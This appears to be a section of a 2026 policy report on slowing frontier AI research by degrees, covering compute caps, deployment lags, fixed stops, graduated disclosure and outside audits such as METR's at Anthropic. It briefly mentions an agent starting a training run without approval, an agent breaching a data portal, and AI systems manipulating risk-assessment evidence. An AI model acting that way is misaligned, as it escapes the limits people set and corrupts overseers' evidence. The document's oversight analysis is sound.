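Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, came with specific measures. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of the weights and the models' alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. It has also stopped general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and is moving more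 than 100 further technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. The 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build its successors is also one of these measures, and Amodei calls it an experiment.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time such measures would gain. The table combines figures from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

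| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later, respectively |
| A 15 per cent cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion" comes about a year later |

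The six-week delay has little effect because the company's research continues in the meantime. When training begins in January, the company can use whatever its researchers have learned since November. A waiting period delays the help each new model gives to research, and those delays accumulate. The estimates are highly uncertain, however, and all come from the same organisation, so they don't confirm one another. Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

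Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland's estimate is about right, the delay would reduce Anthropic's technical lead only a little, although the company may lose sales while customers wait for the new model. The measure would then be weak and involve little sacrifice, making it easier for Anthropic to keep but less impressive as a signal to rivals.

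Outsiders also have trouble judging whether a delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post quoting the announcement, asked whether Anthropic might just have reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably report it. The announcement explains what the company wants to improve, but not what test its security and alignment must pass before training starts.

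Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. This condition is not a pause trigger, because he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work will be enough.

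Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. The disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If an extra year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, slowing down within one country might provide that time. Lifland thinks many years are needed, which is longer than the American lead over China, so it would be hard to get enough time without an international agreement.

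### Slowing by degrees

A limit on research can be adjusted more finely than a decision to pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. Regulators would adjust these shares based on measurements of the models' capabilities. Requiring companies to use 100 per cent for customers would amount to a pause, so the same rule could produce anything from a mild slowdown to a near halt.

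Safety research often improves capabilities as well, and a regulator would struggle to tell the two apart. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results of the safety work and most of the code. A company that used the computing power reserved for safety to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group would start by reserving a small share of computing power, perhaps 5 per cent, and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work.

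Larsen and Dean's later proposal directly limits capabilities research. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for such research from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 per cent. This might gain a year. They don't expect that to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up a more lasting arrangement.

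Another proposal from the August paper is a compulsory lag. Companies could use an AI model for research only if they had finished training it at least a set time earlier, perhaps nine months. The rule automatically becomes stricter as research speeds up. When AI improves at its baseline rate, a nine-month-old model is nine months of progress behind the newest. At twice that rate, it is 18 months of baseline progress behind, and at four times the rate, it is three years behind. A fixed lag therefore works as a graduated safeguard without anyone having to measure automation, though auditors would have to check which models a company used.

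The AI Futures Project argues that time is more valuable later in AI development, when moving too fast is more dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research. A fixed cap on computing power gains most of its time earlier, while AI is still fairly weak, whereas a lag shifts more of the slowdown to the later period. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) nevertheless rate caps as about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research at once and a lag keeps working later.

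Amodei recommends that the waiting period apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by releasing many small updates to its research model, none of them significant by itself. Lifland's estimates are based on the generous assumption that every incremental improvement has to wait.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions how much slowing capabilities research adds to safety. In his economic model, a company can take computing power for safety research from its customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent under a more optimistic starting assumption. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results conflict with the AI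 Futures Project's plan to give customers more computing power. However, the regulator in Gan's model can delay each capability only up to a deadline, which probably explains some of the result. The model also gives some support for committing in advance, because fixing the share for safety before knowing how well safety research will work makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless that research also improves capabilities.

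One of these limits could depend on measured automation, though none has to. A company might limit capabilities research to 60 per cent of its computing power at a pace of 1×, and lower the limit by 20 points for each further 1×, so that it reached zero at 4×. At METR's estimate of 1.9× for Anthropic, the limit would be 42 per cent, and an error of 0.1× would change it by two points. In principle, capabilities research would stop at 4× without anyone having to declare a pause.

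The limit would probably never tighten into a full pause. As it tightened, progress would slow, the measured pace would fall and the limit would ease again, until the company settled at some intermediate speed. That is a good result if the worry is speed, but not if the worry is how capable the models are or how little people understand them, because both problems can keep growing at a steady pace.

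The Institute for Progress, an American policy institute, proposes a threshold that triggers a milder response than a pause. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends first specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed the threshold for one of these activities, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Overall progress might still be much faster than today. The threshold gives everyone a common signal, and companies have less reason to deny crossing it because doing so disrupts their work less than a pause would. The paper leaves the hard part, setting the thresholds, to later analysis.

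### A gradual rule with a few fixed stops

Most duties could rise continuously, while a few events would still require a company to stop some activity. Suppose that for each percentage point of its research that AI leads, Northgate must wait one day before using a new model for research. It must also stop some activity if any of three specified events occurs.

In January AI leads 30 per cent of the work, the wait is 30 days and no stop applies. In March the share is 38 per cent, and the logs show that an agent started a large training run without the required approval. All agents lose permission to start such runs until Northgate finds and fixes the cause. In June the share reaches 50 per cent, the point at which Northgate must have a separate network for its weights, but the network isn't ready. Northgate may carry on with its existing models but can't begin training a more capable one.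 In September the share is 62 per cent, and for a month no person has made or rejected a decision in the company's research on training data. That line of research stops until people can explain it and are making the decisions again.

| Event | What an auditor would check | What stops | Easiest way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs a whole line of research | Whether people made real decisions in it | That line of research | Give someone a token decision |
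| An agent takes a step reserved for people | Logs and approvals | The agents' permission to take such steps | Let people approve everything |
| A safeguard is late | Whether the safeguard exists and works | Training of more capable models | Declare an unfinished safeguard complete |

A rule for stopping fully autonomous research would be more reliable if it were triggered by an absence of human decisions than if it required a grader to rate every task in a line of research at AL5. With 20 tasks, and a 5 per cent chance of rating each one too low, the grader would recognise a fully autonomous line only 36 per cent of the time. Planting flawed proposals would help to show when human decisions are only token.

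The second stop is the easiest to observe, since an approval either exists or doesn't. But it applies only after the agent has acted, the same fault that made bank-capital triggers late. Software that blocks unapproved runs is a better first defence, with the stop as a backup. Innocent mistakes would also trigger the stop, such as an agent relying on an approval that had expired an hour earlier. That is tolerable if the company can restart within a day or two.

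One advantage of pausing when a safeguard is late is that nobody must first prove that a model is dangerous. Lifland notes that Amodei sees promise in the similar idea of blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic's delay in November followed the same pattern, except that the company set the standard itself at the time. A published list of safeguards, with the date or automation level at which each is due, would turn such a decision into a rule.

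The pace of progress would make a poor fourth stop. If an estimate had the same proportional uncertainty as METR's estimate for Anthropic, a company whose true pace was 4× could easily be estimated at anywhere from about 2.7× to 5.9×, and a stop at 4× would be open to dispute across that whole range. Pace is better suited to the gradual duties, where an error in the estimate changes little.

The fixed stops do bring back part of the threshold problem. Northgate can train a new model at 49 per cent without the separate network, but not at 50. Unlike with an ordinary capability threshold, the company can avoid the stop by finishing the network on time. It then passes 50 per cent without interruption and has no reason to dispute the measurement. Only a company that is behind on the network has a motive to report 49, and auditors would know which companies those were. The gradual duties apply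 throughout, so a company wrongly judged to be short of a stop still has most of its safeguards.

Borderline cases will still require judgement. Amodei wants a law that lets the government block training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, through a clearly defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving the government that power but still expects contested decisions. Setting a few conditions in advance that require a stop would settle the clearer cases and leave officials more time for the others.

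Because the stops are narrow, Northgate could bear the loss of one line of research for three weeks, so it would have less reason to rewrite the rule than Anthropic had to drop its promise of a general pause. But its rivals, the government and the four researchers who wanted a moment to act together might hardly notice such an interruption. To address this, a rule could require the company to halt all training of more capable models for a fixed period, and to announce the halt, if two stops occurred in the same quarter or the same one occurred again within a year.

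A company could probably promise a halt of a few weeks on its own, since Anthropic accepted a comparable delay in November. Longer halts face the same argument that led Anthropic to end its original commitment, and they are unlikely to hold unless the law also imposes them on competitors.

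## Disclosure and outside verification

A halt at 50 per cent automation achieves little if nobody outside the company knows when the company reaches that level. As automation rises, a company can report more often, in more detail, to more people and with less delay. None of this slows its research much, so disclosure is one of the easiest duties to increase gradually. Verifying these reports is much harder, and a graduated rule needs more verification than a single threshold.

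### Disclosure that rises by degrees

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days earlier. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment than any model it has already analysed in public.

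These intervals stay the same however much of the research AI does. On the slowest schedule, the latest Risk Report can be seven months out of date by the time the next one appears. At 2× the baseline rate of progress, those seven months are equivalent to 14 months at the baseline rate. A monthly report with a ten-day delay would never be more than about 40 days out of date.

The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, so a slow determination delays the disclosure even if staff are already using the model. A model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always counts as riskier, but in August the company had no work at that level. Other cases are a matter of judgement. It would be better to count the 30 days from the day a model becomes available to most employees. According to Brinsa, METR used that date in its own assessment, and an auditor could confirm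 it from access logs.

The notice period could also match the waiting period. If Anthropic's 14-day wait for new frontier models and the 30-day notice period started on the same day, a model could help build its successors for 16 days before the company had to publish anything about its risks.

A rule can also gradually widen the audience for a company's disclosures as automation rises. Anthropic already prepares several versions of each Risk Report. The public gets a redacted one, regular staff get one with minimal redactions, and at least 200 employees see the full text. At a higher automation level, the company's home government could receive the full text too. The public version need not gain detail as quickly, because a description of how AI agents do research becomes more useful to rivals as the agents improve. But the fact that AI leads 40 per cent of the work reveals very little,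 so companies could publish figures like that at every level.

The table shows how such a rule might look. The numbers are illustrative, but California and New York do use these incident deadlines.

| Disclosure | AI leads under 25% of research | 25% to 50% | Over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular report | Every three months | Every two months | Monthly |
| Detail | One figure for the company | A figure for each type of task | Also every line of research that AI leads throughout |
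| Who sees the full figures | An outside reviewer | Also the government | Both, with access to the underlying logs |
| Notice of a riskier internal model | 30 days after most staff can use it | 14 days | Before it does any research |
| Notice of a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 24 hours |

### What laws and proposals require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This duty is the most relevant to research automation. Pistillo and colleagues point out that reports published when a model is released do not cover how a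 company organises its research or how much of that research AI agents now do.

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main disclosures | Requires automation figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Framework, model reports, summaries of internal risk; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Law since December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety framework; incidents within 72 hours | No |
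| EU code of practice | Final since July 2025; voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding duties | Framework, and model reports to the EU's AI Office; incidents within 2 to 15 days | No |
| California Government Operations Agency | Recommendation only | Automation levels, much as Anthropic reports them | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Safety frameworks, with a role for independent verification organisations | No specific figures |
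| Apollo Research's standard | Proposal, November 2026 | Measures of how far AI has taken over review and decisions | Yes |

The EU code has the clearest example of graduated deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines depend on the severity of the incident, not on how far AI research is automated, but they could depend on both. Faster notice would have mattered in 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and the government was not told until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

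Pistillo and colleagues want a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set up a task force that would quickly write a first version of their standard. Companies could then report their figures to the government in confidence, include them in the reports that state laws already require, or both. Independent assessors or officials would check the figures. The government would need such information to use the emergency powers in two current bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. For example, officials would have reason to consider intervening if monitors suddenly raised many more flags and people took much longer to deal with them.

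None of the laws in the table makes disclosure depend on automation. California's quarterly summary is probably the quickest route to a graduated duty, since developers already prepare it and the state could ask for automation figures in the same document.

In autumn 2026 the most timely public information came from disclosures made under securities law. Anthropic revised the account of its acceleration in its investor prospectus twice between 26 October and 10 November, while its next Risk Report isn't due until mid-February 2027. Anthropic probably updated the prospectus more quickly because companies are legally liable for misleading investors, but this kind of disclosure is available only from companies that sell shares to the public.

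### Why a quantity is harder to check

An auditor checking a single threshold only has to determine whether the company is above or below it, so a rough check is enough when the company is far from the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent and Northgate reports that AI leads 26 per cent of its tasks. If outsiders re-rate 50 randomly chosen tasks and also get 26 per cent, their margin of error is about 12 points, so Northgate is clearly below the threshold.

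Under a continuous scale, the auditor has to confirm that the figure is 26 and not, say, 31. A margin of error of 2.5 points requires checking about 1,200 tasks. If each task takes an hour and the check is done four times a year, this is full-time work for two or three people, about as many as METR had at Anthropic for its whole assessment. A scale with widely spaced steps takes less work to verify, except when the company is close to a step.

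A larger sample doesn't help if the list of tasks is wrong. The developer usually writes the list, chooses the records and supplies the grader, as Anthropic did for its index. OpenAI uses the same list of tasks but, as Pistillo and colleagues note, publishes its agents' success rates instead of the tasks' automation levels, so readers can't compare the two sets of figures to tell which company has automated more.

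The evidence is mostly private. METR observed that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, which the public saw only in summary. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest. The company's policy allows redactions for legal reasons, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason.

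Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence, a problem that bank auditors don't have. An index that Claude compiles and grades would be vulnerable to such manipulation. Auditors therefore need some original records that no AI system could have altered, and some ratings by people or by another developer's model.

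### METR at Anthropic

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the best test so far of whether outsiders can verify such figures. Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than it had expected, including scores for unreleased models, but could refuse particular requests. METR never asked to use those models and had no access to them, so it could analyse the scores but not rerun the tests.

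METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most useful in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

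Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, because an assessment meant to reduce the risks of rapid progress shouldn't help rivals speed up. But the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

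This matters more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. METR's team was not unanimous. Other experts with the same evidence might well have reached a different figure, and the public can't tell how different.

METR also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped partway through the assessment. Several proposals for gradually slowing AI research would limit how companies divide their computing power, and Anthropic publishes its own division as one of its three measures of the pace of development. An independent check would have shown how well outsiders can confirm such a figure.

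Larsen and Dean have designed such a check. A company would log every workload on its chips, with the hours used and details such as who ran it, which model it involved and what data it used. They think the basic version has too many loopholes to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under heavy pressure to exploit them. They estimate that further measures could let auditors keep the error to about 6 per cent. At a company with 500,000 chips, that is 30,000 chips, which is enough for a lot of hidden research, but the check is probably still accurate enough for a limit that changes in steps of 20 points.

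### Embedded assessors

Outside evaluators are now getting longer-term access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the six-member team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

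The terms of publication are also better. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Some evidence about an acceleration could still fall into these categories, so the new terms may not prevent important redactions.

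Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR now works with both companies, so it could in principle apply the same measure to each, allowing a comparison that the companies' own figures don't.

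SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

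METR's record partly answers the first objection. It found Anthropic's February argument inadequate, disputed the wording of the August report and told readers how much of its evidence Anthropic had redacted. It takes no payment from Anthropic. Anthropic also says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. But METR can't answer the objection about authority by behaving well. Bank examiners keep their access when a bank dislikes their findings because the law gives it to them. Anthropic and other companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge does not secure an evaluator's access as a law does.

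*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale for the quality of outside checks that would make these arrangements easier to compare. It has four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's eleven-week assessment seems closer to the bottom of this scale. Embedded staff make the checking more continuous, but they still largely depend on information from the company's systems and employees. METR itself said that the methods used in a 2025 review of Anthropic's work would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

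The assurance level could rise with automation. At low automation, a yearly audit that assumes the company is honest may be enough. Once AI leads most of the research, deception becomes more profitable for the company and easier for its AI systems, so auditors should no longer assume honesty. However, work on continuous verification would need to start early, as it would for a secure data centre.

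### Lowering the measurement without lowering automation

A company can reduce its reported automation without lying or giving people any more of the work. Suppose Northgate lists 100 tasks and AI leads 40 of them. The company merges 20 of the AI-led tasks, all to do with cleaning data, into a single task, which may make the list tidier. AI now leads 21 of 81 tasks, and the measurement has fallen from 40 to 26 per cent.

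The best protection is to report figures from both the old and new task lists for a year after any change. Statisticians do something similar when they change the basket of goods in a price index. Fixing each task's weight by the hours it took before automation would also make merging tasks pointless.

| What the company does | How an auditor could detect it |
|---|---|
| Merges AI-led tasks or splits human-led ones | Compare the results from the old and new lists |
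| Has people approve work they haven't examined | Plant flawed proposals and check how long each approval takes |
| Adds trivial human instructions so that AL4 work looks like AL3 | Repeat a sample of the tasks without the instructions |
| Moves automated work to a contractor, a subsidiary or an unmeasured platform | Match the task records against spending and computing logs |
| Switches to a grader that gives lower automation levels | Have both graders rate the same tasks |
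| Automates less while the measurement is under way | Choose the dates at random, afterwards |

Using a nominal human approver is probably the most tempting of these methods, because it takes almost no effort and can look like a safeguard. A manager who approves 200 proposals in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each. Counting rejections is a poor test of whether the manager reviews proposals carefully, since the manager could reject a few unimportant ones to look attentive. Planting flawed proposals is a better test because the auditor knows which ones should be rejected.

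Trivial human instructions are harder to detect. An auditor could have the agent repeat the task without them, and if it does just as well, the AI was leading the work. Repeating large experiments is expensive, so the auditor would have to limit this check to cheaper tasks.

A company can avoid a measurement by moving automated research to systems that the measurement doesn't cover. Anthropic's published monitoring figures, for example, cover only its most-used internal platform. That is a sensible place to start, and nothing suggests that Anthropic chose it to hide anything, but a rule based on one platform would encourage companies to automate on another. Computing logs are the best check because automated research needs chips wherever it happens.

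Employees are another safeguard. If at least 200 of them see the unredacted Risk Report, a company that falsifies its automation figures must either deceive many people who know how the work is done or rely on all of them to keep quiet. Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches anonymously and bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers at the large developers it covers. This safeguard weakens as automation rises, because fewer people know how the work is done.

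### What a regular record adds

Frequent measurement gives a company more chances to manipulate its figures, but it also makes manipulation easier to notice. A company that assesses a single threshold once has to defend only one argument, while one that reports every month has to produce figures consistent with last month's, its computing logs and what its staff remember. If Northgate's figure falls from 40 to 26 per cent in the month it changes its task list, outsiders will know to examine that change. Auditors also learn from each round which questions to ask in the next.

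Repeated reviews seem to have improved METR's scrutiny of Anthropic's reports, though greater access probably helped at least as much as practice did. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) had to judge a case that relied heavily on a small survey. By the autumn, it had the private version of the August report and a series of benchmark scores, so it could calculate an acceleration independently and compare it with Anthropic's wording. It could also describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions about the August report.

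The reviews did not measure automation consistently. The February review used a staff survey and the October review used a benchmark growth rate, so comparing them doesn't show how much automation changed in between. Only Anthropic and METR can see much of the autumn evidence. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, a new evaluator might have to start almost from the beginning.

A graduated rule could require every company to calculate the same few figures by the same method each month. Each company would deposit its figures with a government body, along with the sampled tasks and ratings behind them, and could add corrections but not replace the originals. An auditor in 2028 could then re-rate the tasks behind a 2026 figure to check whether the company had calculated it fairly. The public might see only a summary, which would protect commercial secrets.
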